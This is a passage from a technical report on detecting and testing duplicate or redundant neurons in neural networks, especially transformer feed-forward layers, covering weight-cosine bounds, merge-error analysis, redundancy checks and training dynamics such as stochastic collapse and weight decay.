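Two of their findings are relevant to the search for duplicates. The first is that neurons that weaken what they read are mostly in early layers in GPT-2 but tend to appear in late layers in gated models. The finding that literal duplicates are rare comes from GPT-2 and Pythia, and this difference is a reason not to assume that duplicates are also rare in Llama or Gemma.

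Second, the gate and up weights of most neurons are close to perpendicular, even when both seem to respond to the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, in two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses them as gate and up weights has a strongly positive activation only when both coordinates are strongly positive, a narrower condition than either alone.

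With double checking, neurons can detect the same concept in many ways. Two neurons can both respond to one direction without having similar weights, as with the beginning-of-sequence neurons in GPT-2. If each neuron's gate weights have a cosine of 0.71 with that direction, the two neurons' gate weights may have a cosine of only about 0.5 with each other. The same is true of their up weights.

### Using the within-neuron cosine to rule out a pair

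The within-neuron cosine has one use in a search for duplicates. Exact duplicates have the same input and output directions, so they must have the same angle between input and output. Near-duplicates must have nearly equal angles.

The triangle inequality, which holds for angles between vectors, makes this exact. Take two plain neurons whose within-neuron angles are α₁ and α₂. If the angle between their input weights is θ_in and the angle between their output weights is θ_out, then

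|α₁ − α₂| ≤ θ_in + θ_out

because you can get from the first neuron's input direction to its output direction by way of the second neuron's input and output. The larger of θ_in and θ_out must be at least half of the difference on the left. The lower of the pair's two between-neuron cosines, which is its two-sided score, therefore can't exceed cos(|α₁ − α₂|/2).

If one neuron has a within-neuron cosine of −0.8 and another has 0.3, their angles are 143° and 73°. Half the difference is about 35°, so their two-sided score can't be higher than the cosine of that angle, 0.82. This rules them out as literal duplicates without a direct comparison. The bound holds for any preprocessing, as long as it is the same for both neurons.

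Within-neuron cosines rule out fewer potential partners when the threshold for a match is lower. If a neuron's within-neuron cosine is 0 and a match requires a cosine of at least 0.99 on both the input and output sides, its partner's within-neuron cosine must lie between −0.28 and 0.28. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 widens that range to −0.78 to 0.78, which would exclude almost nothing in models whose within-neuron cosines rarely exceed 0.8 in magnitude.

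The rule also can't exclude merging two plain neurons that match only on the input side, because their within-neuron cosines can differ by any amount.

Two gated neurons can be literal duplicates only if all three of their within-neuron cosines match, using absolute values for the two that involve the gate. These cosines can also rule out some merges. If two neurons have equal gates and collinear up weights, the absolute cosine between gate and up weights must be the same in both. If they have equal gates and collinear output weights, the absolute cosine between gate and output weights must be the same. A pair that differs on both cosines can't merge exactly in either way. In practice, the first comparison will exclude few pairs, because most neurons' gate and up weights have a cosine near zero.

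Comparing every pair of neurons is quick, so the rule saves little time. It is more useful for checking a reported match. If a list includes two neurons as near-copies but their within-neuron cosines are −0.8 and 0.3, the list contains a mistake.

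## Checking whether a matched pair is redundant

Suppose a search finds two neurons in the same layer whose weights match closely but not exactly. To test whether one is redundant, you can compare their activations on a large body of text, look at the inputs on which they disagree most, and finally replace one with the other and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Each check takes more work than the one before, so it makes sense to drop a pair as soon as it fails one. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

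### What a correlation of 0.9 costs

To remove neuron j, you need a substitute for its activation. The simplest is α a_i + β, where a_i is neuron i's activation and α and β are constants. With p_i and p_j as the output weights, the pair then writes

a_i p_i + (α a_i + β) p_j = a_i (p_i + α p_j) + β p_j

Neuron i gets the output weights p_i + α p_j, the layer's output bias gains β p_j, and neuron j disappears.

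How good can this substitute be? Write V_i and V_j for the variances of the two activations and C for their covariance. Whatever α is, the best β makes the average error zero. The mean squared error is then the variance of a_j − α a_i, which is

V_j − 2αC + α² V_i

This is smallest when α = C/V_i, where it equals V_j − C²/V_i. Because the squared correlation ρ² is C²/(V_i V_j), the remaining error is

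(1 − ρ²) V_j

So merging loses a share 1 − ρ² of neuron j's variance:

| Activation correlation | Variance lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% |

A correlation of 0.9 sounds like near-identity, but the typical error is still 44% of the neuron's standard deviation. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* uses almost the same merge, with a slightly different slope. A tuning run on ten small networks compared correlation cutoffs of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995, and 0.99 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and size. (Anyone reusing the method should note that its printed bias correction multiplies the constant by the kept neuron's outgoing weights. The derivation above requires the removed neuron's.)

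The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, since the formula squares it. Two gated neurons with a correlation of −1 can be merged perfectly by using a negative α.

The size of the error depends on which neuron you remove. Removing neuron j adds an error to the residual stream with mean squared size (1 − ρ²) V_j ‖p_j‖², so the error is smaller if you remove the neuron with the smaller product of activation variance V_j and squared output length ‖p_j‖². If one neuron's product is four times the other's, removing that neuron instead of the other makes the mean squared error four times as large.

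A few extreme tokens can inflate a correlation. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 50 on the first token of every 1,000-token text, and unrelated activations with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere else. Their correlation is 0.71, entirely because of the first token. It is therefore worth computing correlations with and without the first token of each text.

Comparing neurons in pairs can also miss redundancy. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) defines a unit as redundant if its activations are a linear combination of other units' activations in the same layer. Suppose neuron 3's activation is always the sum of neuron 1's and neuron 2's, which are independent and have equal variance. Its correlation with each is only 0.71, so merging it into either one loses half its variance. But if you add its output weights to those of both, you can delete it and lose nothing.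 To find such cases, you can regress each neuron's activation on several others at once. Merging the neuron into those others loses a fraction 1 − R² of its variance, where R² is the fraction the regression explains.

### Disagreements on rare inputs

Correlation averages over all the text, so rare inputs barely affect it. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3 on a word that makes up 1% of tokens, and one of them has the same activation on a second word that makes up 0.01%. Both have zero activation on all other tokens. Their correlation is 0.995, and merging them loses only 1% of the variance. But if you remove the neuron that detects both words, that 1% is its whole response to the second word, which would occur about 10,000 times in the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used.

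Gurnee and colleagues suspected that apparent copies differ in this way. One can look for such differences by fitting α and β, then reading the tokens where the error a_j − (α a_i + β) is largest in absolute value. If those tokens have something in common, such as a particular word or programming language, the neurons do different jobs on them, even if their correlation is high.

It also helps to compare the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly, for example by what they are about. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) do this for image models in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They collect the images, or parts of images, that activate a neuron most, convert each into a vector with a separate model such as CLIP, and average the vectors. The cosine between two neurons' averages measures how similar their subject matter is. In their ImageNet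 experiments, about 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average.

Comparing these averages is useful for finding neurons that deserve the same label, but two neurons could respond to different pictures of dogs and still get almost the same average. To be merged, the neurons have to respond to the same inputs. A better test is to take the tokens on which one neuron is most active, say the top 1,000, and look up the other neuron's activation on them. The test should then be repeated with the neurons swapped, because one might fire on only a subset of the tokens that activate the other.

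Two neurons could share their strongest trigger but have different weaker ones. Using Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski ran an automated test of how distinctive a neuron's activating examples are. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on their strongest activations. They did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations, where a single neuron's examples tended to fall into several clusters. The sample used to compare two neurons should therefore include moderate activations too.

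### Merging the pair and measuring the damage

For pairs that pass these checks, the decisive test is to fit α and β on one sample of text, merge the neurons, and run the altered model on another sample.

The usual measure of damage is the change in the model's loss, where loss is how badly it predicts the text. Average loss can hide changes, though, because a merge might improve some predictions and worsen others. KL divergence between the original and altered predictions is never negative, so it can't cancel in this way. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that two image classifiers can be equally accurate without computing the same function. They therefore counted how many predicted labels stayed the same when they removed units, whether or not the labels were right.

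A small change in loss means little on its own, because most single neurons have a small effect on a large model. You need to know how much damage the merge could have done. The cleanest comparison keeps neuron j fixed and varies its partner:

- **The weight match** is the neuron under test.
- **A random neuron from the same layer** gives the damage when the partner is no help. Its correlation with j will usually be near zero, so α is near zero too, and the merge amounts to replacing j with its average activation.
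- **The neuron whose activations correlate most strongly with j's** shows how well any single partner could do.

Suppose these three merges give average KL divergences of 0.002, 0.010 and 0.001. The divergence is 80% lower with the weight match than with the second merge, and 90% lower with the best partner, so the weight match is nearly as good as any partner in the layer. If all three merges give 0.0001, the model hardly uses neuron j on this text, and the test can't show whether the neuron has a duplicate.

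Keeping j fixed avoids an unfair comparison between different neurons. In GPT-2 and Pythia, neurons with close weight matches were disproportionately universal neurons, which tend to have long weight vectors. Merging these matched neurons might do more damage than merging randomly chosen ones simply because the matched neurons matter more.

The formula also predicts roughly how much less damage a more correlated partner should do. These merges all leave an error along the same direction, p_j, and for small errors KL divergence grows with the square of the error's size. A partner with a correlation of 0.9 should therefore do about 19% as much damage as a random partner. If it does much more than that, the remaining errors probably fall on tokens where neuron j matters most, so those tokens are worth going back to read.

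A redundancy check should measure the damage before any retraining, because retraining can repair some of it. Verma, Murray and Duh (2025), in *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, merged entire feed-forward layers. They matched neurons across neighbouring layers by correlation, averaged the matched neurons' weights, and made the layers share the result. When they merged a third of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers and retrained for up to 100,000 steps, perplexity rose by only about 1.

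The choice of layers made a clear difference before retraining, but afterwards three randomly chosen groups of layers did about equally well. Retraining can repair a bad merge as well as a good one, so a good score after retraining is weak evidence that the original components were redundant.

Merges that are harmless individually may do damage when combined. Casper and colleagues distinguish units that you can each remove on their own from sets that you can remove together. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Shilov and colleagues could remove any one of their six "an" neurons with little effect, but not all six. To find out how many neurons you can remove from a model, you have to merge cumulatively and recompute the remaining matches as you go.

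### Why deleting a neuron is a different test

Deleting neuron j and leaving neuron i unchanged removes all of a_j p_j, including the part that neuron i could have supplied. If the two neurons are identical, deleting one halves their joint output, so the damage could be large even though the pair is perfectly redundant.

The method in Srinivas and Babu's *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) removes one of two neurons with similar weights and adds its outgoing weights to the other's, a step they call surgery. They tested how much this step matters on a small spam classifier with 20 hidden neurons. The error stayed low as they removed more neurons, but without surgery the method failed completely.

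Casper and colleagues show that a unit can be removable without being redundant, and redundant without being removable. They start from a network whose last hidden layer has activations u and output weights θ, then build networks twice as wide that compute exactly the same function:

| Activations in the wider layer | Output weights | Deleting the second half | Is the second half redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
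| u and a copy of u | θ and 0 | Changes nothing | Yes |
| u and unrelated activations v | θ and 0 | Changes nothing | No |
| u and a copy of u | (θ + b)/2 and (θ − b)/2, with b large | Changes the output a lot | Yes |

For a single unit in the last row with θ = 2 and b = 10, the two copies have output weights of 6 and −4, which add up to 2. When both copies have an activation of 1, the network outputs 2. Deleting the second copy changes the output to 6, while merging the copies by adding their output weights keeps it at 2.

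The numbers of removable and redundant units also change differently across trained networks. When Casper and colleagues widened ResNet18 image classifiers, the number of removable units grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant units grew at about the same rate as the network. In AlexNet, changing how they set the starting weights increased one kind and reduced the other. A count based on deletion could therefore differ a lot from one based on merging.

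### How later layers can hide the damage

Deleting or merging a neuron introduces an error that passes through every later layer before it reaches the predictions. Casper and colleagues mention that this error could disappear if later layers don't use the neuron's output.

Later neurons can also correct the error caused by removing neuron j. Suppose j contributes 1 unit along some direction in the stream, everything else contributes 5, and a later neuron removes 80% of the total. That leaves 1.2 units with j and 1 unit without it, so the difference shrinks from 1 unit to 0.2. A later layer may also contain a backup neuron that fires only when a signal that is normally present is missing, and then supplies it.

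In these cases, the predictions barely change, but not because neurons i and j are alike. Merging j into a random neuron would look almost as harmless, which is another reason to include random partners. If the random merge does look harmless, you can check for compensation by recording what each later layer adds to the stream in the original model, then running the merged model with those recorded contributions in place of its own. This stops later layers from reacting to the merge, so the only change in the predictions comes from the error's direct path to the output. If the damage is much larger in this run than in the ordinary run of the merged model, later layers were compensating.

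### Evidence that matching weights predict matching behaviour

Some of the best evidence on whether a two-sided weight match predicts behaviour comes from comparing neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse approximations of feed-forward layers. Like a neuron, each feature has a direction it reads (its encoder) and a direction it writes (its decoder).

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared features with neurons in 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For each feature, they looked for a neuron that matched it on both the input and output sides, using the neuron's effective encoders for the input side. In most of the transcoders, the matches formed a distinct cluster that a cosine threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 separated from the rest. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the matched features were a minority but accounted for more than half of all feature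 activations.

The matched pairs behaved alike. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature would fire, and the median AUC was at least 0.977. Here AUC is the chance that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a feature matched a neuron's negative activations, they reversed the comparison.

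These cosines are far below the 0.99 or so that a literal duplicate would have, but the neurons still behaved in closely related ways, so moderate matches are worth testing.

But a high AUC doesn't mean one unit could replace the other. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median feature fired only 0.34 times as often as its neuron. This doesn't lower the AUC, which depends only on the order of the neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron fires on 3% of tokens, with exponentially distributed activations, and a feature copies it but has a higher threshold and fires on only 1%. The AUC is exactly 1, but the correlation is about 0.89, so a linear fit would leave 20% of the variance unexplained.

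The match was also looser for weaker features. Shabalin and Piotrowski ranked the neurons in the same layer by activation on each token. A matched neuron's median rank was as high as 12th when its feature was the most active, but about 250th when its feature was the 32nd most active.

This bears only indirectly on two neurons in one layer. Training pushes a transcoder to imitate the layer, so a feature can lower the transcoder's error by copying a neuron, but nothing comparable pushes one neuron to copy another. Shabalin and Piotrowski also chose their thresholds by looking at where the cluster separated from the rest, and the best value ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the transcoder. Pairs of neurons may not form such a cluster, so a cosine of 0.6 could mean something different for them. The AUC results concern when units fire, and don't show what would happen if a feature's output replaced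 its neuron's.

Behaviour can match when weights don't, as one of their case studies shows. They looked at eight features in Gemma 3 4B that each fire most at a particular distance into a line of text. Seven had a neuron whose activation rose and fell with distance in a similar way, but for one of those seven, the neuron's weights didn't match the feature's.

### Choosing pairs by weights or by activations

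Srinivas and Babu chose which neurons to merge from the weights alone. Let w_i and w_j be two neurons' input weights with their biases included. Changing the input to ReLU or a sigmoid by some amount never changes its output by more than that amount, so the difference between the two activations is at most |(w_i − w_j) · x|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖ ‖x‖. The mean squared error from replacing a_j with a_i is therefore no more than

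‖p_j‖² ‖w_i − w_j‖² × average of ‖x‖²

The last factor is the same for every pair, so the other two are enough to rank pairs without running the network. The bound is very loose. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, it overstates the mean squared difference between two pre-activations by a factor equal to the number of dimensions, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. The ranking can still be good, although it treats all input directions alike, as a plain cosine does.

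They tested the method on a digit classifier with a 500-neuron layer and an accuracy of 99.06%:

| Neurons removed | Merging similar neurons | Removing those with the smallest weights | Removing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
| 400 | 98.47% | 97.60% | 92.07% |
| 450 | 97.55% | 92.87% | 86.35% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

Merging did best throughout, by a very large margin once few neurons remained. But merging transferred each removed neuron's output weights to its partner, while the other two methods appear to have only deleted neurons. The results therefore don't show how much of the advantage came from choosing similar partners. Merging random pairs in the same way would have separated the effect of similarity from the effect of transferring the weights.

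Studies that choose neurons by their activations can report far more redundancy. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, concluded that up to 85% of the neurons in BERT, an early transformer, were redundant. They use "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of each layer's output vector, not the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. These coordinates don't have the kind of input and output weights compared here.

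Dalvi and colleagues correlated these coordinates over about 44,000 tokens, grouped those with high absolute correlations, and kept one at random from each group. They trained classifiers on the remaining coordinates for tasks such as labelling parts of speech and judging sentiment. Average accuracy didn't fall after they removed 85% of BERT's coordinates, or 92% of those in XLNet, a similar model.

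At that setting, groups could form with an average absolute correlation as low as 0.3. A linear fit at a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91% of the variance unexplained, so most of the information in the discarded coordinates could be lost. The result shows that these tasks need only a small part of the information in the model. Dalvi and colleagues didn't test whether the model could run without the other coordinates, because they tested newly trained classifiers and left the model itself unchanged.

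At a stricter setting, about 95% of the groups contained only coordinates from the same or neighbouring layers. This is probably partly because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a coordinate tends to correlate with itself one layer later.

*Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* compares the two approaches. The study trained ten networks with different random seeds to recognise handwritten digits, using hidden layers of 1,024 sigmoid neurons. It then grouped each layer's neurons with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, once by their input weights, bias and output weights, and once by their activations on 10,000 training images. It replaced each group with a single neuron whose input weights were either an average of the group's input weights or fitted to the group's recorded activations.

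Grouping by weights and then fitting to activations gave the highest average accuracy on 10,000 test images. When few neurons remained, grouping by weights beat grouping by activations. Pictures of clothing showed the same pattern, though the differences were smaller. With random noise as input instead of real images, grouping by activations did much worse, but fitting to activations still helped. The paper gives the accuracies only as plots.

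The study suggests that activations on a sample capture only part of what a neuron does, while its weights summarise all of it. That may be right, but the comparison changes two things at once. The weight description includes what each neuron writes, and the activation description doesn't. Output weights turn out to matter when the replacement is a new neuron. For any two neurons,

a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)(p₁ + p₂) + ½(a₁ − a₂)(p₁ − p₂)

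The first term is what a new neuron would write if its activation were the average of the two and its output weights were their sum, which is close to what the study's neurons are fitted to produce. The second term is the error, which is zero if the two activations or the two sets of output weights are equal. If the activations differ by 1 on some token and the output weights have length 1, the error has length 0.71 when the output weights are perpendicular and 0.32 when their cosine is 0.8. So the more similar the output weights are, the more the activations can differ for the same error, as long as a single neuron can compute something close to their average. A single neuron often can't do this for two ReLU neurons with different triggers.

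Including output weights can change which neurons are grouped together. *Clustering units in neural networks* grouped the hidden units of simple fully connected networks by four measures of similarity. The two upstream measures were how the units' activations vary together and how similarly they react to small changes in the input. The two downstream measures were how similarly the units affect the network's output and how much one unit's effect on the loss depends on the other. The two upstream measures usually produced similar groups, as did the two downstream ones, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups. In networks like these, searching for neurons that fire together would therefore produce largely different candidates to merge than searching for neurons with the same effect.

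## Why exact copies are rare and when training produces them

GPT-2 and Pythia have very few exact duplicate neurons, although nothing in their architecture prevents two neurons from having the same weights. The reason must lie in how the weights are initialized and whether anything in training then makes neurons more similar. Calculations below without a named source are direct calculations, not published results.

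### Identical neurons stay identical

Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Take a neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weights p. At one token, let g be the gradient with respect to the layer's output vector. The chain rule then gives

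gradient for p = σ(z) g

gradient for w = (g · p) σ′(z) x

gradient for b = (g · p) σ′(z)

where σ′(z) is the slope of the activation function at the pre-activation z. If two neurons in a layer have the same w, b and p, all three gradients are the same for both. They take the same step and are still identical afterwards, and so on for the rest of training. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, doesn't separate them either.

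Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Stochastic Collapse* that once two neurons are identical, they stay identical under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. This holds for any learning rate and batch size. They call the set of weight settings in which the two neurons are identical an "invariant set", meaning a region that training can't leave.

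For two neurons to stay identical during training, their input weights, biases and output weights must all match. If only the input weights and biases match, the output weights get the same gradient, but the input weights generally don't. The gradient for the input weights w contains g · p, where g is the loss gradient at the layer's output and p is the neuron's output weights, so different output weights generally make the input weights drift apart. Two neurons that could be merged at one point in training therefore usually can't be merged later unless their output weights also match.

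A random start almost surely contains no identical pair. In GPT-2 small, two neurons would have to agree on 768 input weights and 768 output weights, all drawn at random. Training is very unlikely to make them exactly equal later. With infinitely small steps and a smooth activation function, it can't, because only one training path runs through each weight setting, so two neurons that are identical at any point on a path were identical from its start. Real training takes finite steps and could make two neurons identical, but only by coincidence. Two neurons can still get closer and closer without becoming identical, so the relevant question is whether training brings them near each other.

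### How noise can pull neurons together

Chen and colleagues show that the randomness of SGD can produce exact copies by itself. Let θ be the difference between two neurons, treated as a single number for simplicity. When θ is zero, every batch gives both neurons the same gradient, so the noise can't separate them. When θ is small, the random changes in it are roughly proportional to θ.

Random multiplicative changes like these tend to shrink a quantity. Suppose each step multiplies θ by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together multiply θ by 0.75, so over many steps θ almost certainly approaches zero.

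Chen and colleagues prove that, in one dimension, identical neurons attract nearby ones if

L″(0) + ½ D″(0) > 0

Here L is the average loss as a function of θ, and L″ is its curvature. D measures the strength of the gradient noise and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If L″(0) is positive, separating the neurons raises the loss, so we would expect them to stay together. If L″(0) is negative, separating them would lower the loss, but enough noise can still hold them together.

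One of their examples uses the loss ¼(θ² − 1.5)², which is lowest at θ = ±1.22 and has a local maximum at zero, where its curvature is −1.5. With noise of size ζθ, D″(0) is ζ², so the condition holds when ζ is above √3, about 1.73. In simulations with ζ = 0.1, θ settled near the two minima. With ζ = 2.5, it collapsed to zero, even though the loss has a local maximum there.

Neurons in real networks can differ in many directions (1,537 in GPT-2 small, counting the bias), and the condition may hold in only some of them. Chen and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for this case, but they use experiments to test whether pairs of neurons in deep networks actually collapse. In the smallest experiment, they trained a two-neuron network on random data with noise added to the labels, and the neurons became identical. More noise or a higher learning rate strengthened the effect, but only up to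 a threshold.

### Near-identical neurons in image classifiers

The larger experiments used two convolutional image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Each channel of a convolutional layer acts as a neuron that applies the same weights at every position in the image. Chen and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in both networks because ReLU allows weights to be rescaled without changing the network's output, which would have complicated the search for copies.

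They measured the distance between two neurons' weight vectors as

2‖w_i − w_j‖² / (‖w_i‖² + ‖w_j‖²)

For vectors of equal length, this distance equals 2(1 − cosine), so it is 0 for identical neurons and about 2 for unrelated ones. It also reflects differences in length, which cosine ignores. Two vectors that point in the same direction, one twice as long as the other, have a distance of 0.4.

To count independent neurons, one paper joined each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and grouped neurons whose vectors were close enough. It describes the cutoff both as a distance of 0.1 on its scale and as a difference of 10% of the neurons' norms. For vectors of equal length, the first corresponds to a cosine of 0.95 and the second to 0.995. Only the second is close to the standard for an exact copy.

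After 100,000 training steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, some layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. Sorting the neurons by their incoming weights alone revealed the same groups in their outgoing weights, so neurons in the same group nearly matched in both. In layers where this collapse was strong, the distribution of distances between neurons developed a peak near zero during training, while in other layers the distances stayed around 2.

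Training at a higher learning rate, or for longer at a high initial rate, generally left fewer independent neurons. The paper gives the fraction of independent neurons only in plots, but it reports a large drop in VGG-16 between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the collapse removes excess capacity.

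These runs don't isolate the effect of noise because they all used weight decay, which also shrinks the difference between two neurons, and does so faster at a higher learning rate. A better test kept the learning rate fixed and gave some training images random wrong labels. More wrong labels left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Increasing the batch size should have had the opposite effect to raising the learning rate, but the results were irregular. Chen and colleagues suspect this is related to how they sampled and randomly altered the images.

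They left transformers out of the theory for simplicity, but expect much of it to apply to transformers too. Feed-forward neurons are an easier case than some channels in ResNet-18. There, a skip connection adds an earlier layer's channels directly to a later layer's, so two channels have to match in both layers to stay identical. Feed-forward neurons in a transformer don't have this extra requirement, because the skip connection goes around them.

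The attraction may not be strong enough in a language model. If a model has more patterns to learn than neurons, separating two similar neurons lowers the loss a lot, so L″(0) is strongly negative and it takes more noise to hold them together. The attraction condition also covers only SGD, and language models usually train with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight.

### Five explanations for apparent copies

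Gurnee and colleagues list five possible reasons why GPT-2 seems to use several neurons for one job. Weight decay might favor spreading the job across neurons, or dropout might favor having spares. Some neurons might be left over from earlier in training. The neurons might respond similarly to common inputs but differently to rare ones. Or they might each make a somewhat different error, so that together they are more accurate than any one of them.

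#### Weight decay

Weight decay penalises the sum of all squared weights, so a neuron costs ‖w‖² + ‖p‖² (ignoring its bias). Two neurons that keep the input weights w and each have output weights p/2 compute the same function, at a cost of

2‖w‖² + ½‖p‖²

Splitting the neuron lowers the penalty only if ‖p‖² is more than twice ‖w‖². If w has length 1 and p has length 2, the penalty falls from 5 to 4. If both have length 1, it rises from 2 to 2.5. These are the lengths of the stored weights, before any folding or centring. Gurnee and colleagues report the sum of the two squared lengths, but checking the condition requires each length separately.

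With ReLU, even this advantage disappears, because a single neuron can get the same reduction in the penalty by scaling w and the bias up and p down by the same factor. The penalty is lowest, at 2‖w‖‖p‖, when w and p have equal lengths. For original lengths of 1 and 2, that is 4, the same as for the two copies. If you split the rescaled neuron and rescale each half, each half has a penalty of ‖w‖‖p‖, so the total is still 2‖w‖‖p‖. GELU doesn't allow exact rescaling, so the penalty may still slightly favor splitting in GPT-2 and Pythia.

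Weight decay also favours splitting an effect among neurons that already fire together, even if their input weights differ. Suppose two neurons with different input weights both have an activation of 1 on the word "an", and the layer has to write 4 units in some direction there. The squared output weights sum to 16 if one neuron writes all 4 units, but only 8 if each writes 2, so weight decay penalizes the split less.

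#### Dropout

Dropout randomly sets some values to zero during training and scales up the rest to compensate. If it acts on the neurons' activations, copies of a neuron are useful because they reduce the variance that dropout adds. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a single neuron that contributes 1 unit has a variance of 0.11 from dropout. Two copies that contribute half a unit each, and drop out independently, have a combined variance of 0.056.

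GPT-2 instead applies dropout to the output of the feed-forward layer, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. By then, the layer has already summed the neurons' contributions, so dropout removes the same coordinates from all of them. The variance is 0.11 whether one unit of output comes from one neuron or from ten, so duplicating a neuron gives no protection against dropout.

Pythia-160M, which was trained without dropout, has about the same share of universal neurons as GPT-2 medium. This suggests that dropout isn't needed to produce universal neurons. But the apparent copies that Gurnee and colleagues show come from GPT-2 medium, and a comparable count of copies in Pythia would better test whether copies depend on dropout.

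#### Leftovers from earlier training

A neuron might have been useful early in training and then stopped being useful without changing its behaviour. Weight decay should gradually remove such neurons. At a learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, it shrinks a weight by 0.005% per step, so a weight that receives no other updates loses over 99% of its size in 100,000 steps. The apparent copies were among the universal neurons, which tend to have unusually long weight vectors, so most of them are probably still useful.

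A leftover neuron can still be active, though. If a second neuron took over part of the first one's function, both would still affect the loss, and neither would disappear. The model could then keep using two neurons where one would be enough. Checkpoints saved during training could show whether this happened.

#### Shared common features and different rare ones

Neurons that respond to several unrelated features can look like copies when compared by their activations if they share the most common feature. For example, one neuron might respond to "an" and three rare features, and another to "an" and three different rare features. If the seven features are represented by perpendicular unit vectors, and each neuron's input weights are the sum of the vectors for its four features, the cosine between the neurons' input weights is only 1/4. But if "an" makes up 1% of tokens, each rare feature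 occurs on 0.01%, and every response has the same strength, the correlation between their activations is 0.97.

The two numbers differ so much because the cosine counts rare and common features equally, while the correlation counts each feature by how often it occurs. This explanation predicts the kind of neurons Gurnee and colleagues found, with activations that look the same on most text but different weights.

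The unigram neurons that respond differently to whole words and word pieces are only a partial example, because those inputs aren't necessarily rare.

#### Ensembles

The last explanation is that each neuron detects the same feature with a partly independent error. If every error has variance v and any two errors have correlation r, the average of k neurons has an error variance of

v [1 + (k − 1) r] / k

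Averaging two neurons with independent errors halves the error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance by only a quarter, and if the neurons are exact copies, it doesn't reduce the variance at all. An ensemble therefore needs neurons whose weights differ.

Gurnee and colleagues base this idea on neurons that promote or suppress the same tokens, such as years. They suggest that the suppressing neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and the group gives a better-calibrated estimate than any one neuron could. They don't measure how the neurons' errors correlate.

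This explanation is incomplete for neurons in the same layer, because a single neuron could average the errors before the activation function. Suppose the feature is absent, and errors give two ReLU neurons pre-activations of 2 and −2. Their average activation is 1. A neuron with the average of their input weights and biases has a pre-activation of 0, so it correctly stays off. If the feature is present and adds 5 to each pre-activation, they become 7 and 3, and the pair's average activation and the single neuron's activation are both 5. The single neuron does at least as well in both cases, so something else would have to explain why the model uses two. The ensemble idea is more convincing for neurons in different layers, which read different inputs and can't be replaced by one neuron in this way.

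### What the shortage of literal duplicates rules out

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the scarcity of exact duplicates supports the last two explanations. That scarcity is evidence against any explanation in which the model splits a neuron into exact copies. But several other explanations also predict different weights, including leftovers and the version of weight decay in which existing neurons share an effect.

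Uneven input variance, which can give neurons with different weights nearly the same activations, is another possibility, and it isn't on their list.

Training could easily produce two neurons that compute the same pre-activations with different weights. For each input x, the gradient for a neuron's input weights w is a multiple of x, so plain gradient descent never changes the weights along a direction in which the inputs have no component. Each neuron keeps its random starting values there. Suppose two neurons learn the same weights along the directions the inputs use, but keep unrelated starting weights along the others, and the two parts of each weight vector have equal length. Their pre-activations will be identical if their biases match, but the cosine between their weights will be only about 0.5. Weight decay would slowly remove the difference. Adam could also change the weights along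 the unused directions, because its steps aren't exact multiples of the gradient.

The weight cosines can't separate these accounts, but other measurements could:

| Why the neurons look alike | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Weight decay makes existing neurons share an effect | Models trained without weight decay share effects less |
| Leftovers from earlier training | Removing the neuron does much more damage at an early checkpoint than at the end |
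| Different rare features | The tokens on which the neurons disagree most have something in common |
| Ensemble | The neurons' errors are only weakly correlated, and combining them improves predictions |
| Differences in directions with little variance | The covariance-weighted cosine is close to 1, and the neurons also agree on rare inputs |

The test for an ensemble requires deciding what counts as an error. One approach is to predict each neuron's activation from a label, such as whether the token is "an", and correlate the residuals across neurons. But a neuron's residual would also include any response to a rare feature. To distinguish such a response from an error, you could replace the neuron's activation with the value predicted from the label and measure the model's loss on the affected tokens. The residual was an error if the loss falls, and probably had another function if the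 loss rises.

### Condensation

In some networks, training lines up neurons in the same layer so that they form groups with similar outputs. Xu and colleagues call this condensation. In one of their examples, 100 ReLU neurons with very small starting weights learn a simple function of one variable. The active neurons first gather in a few directions, then spread to more as training continues.

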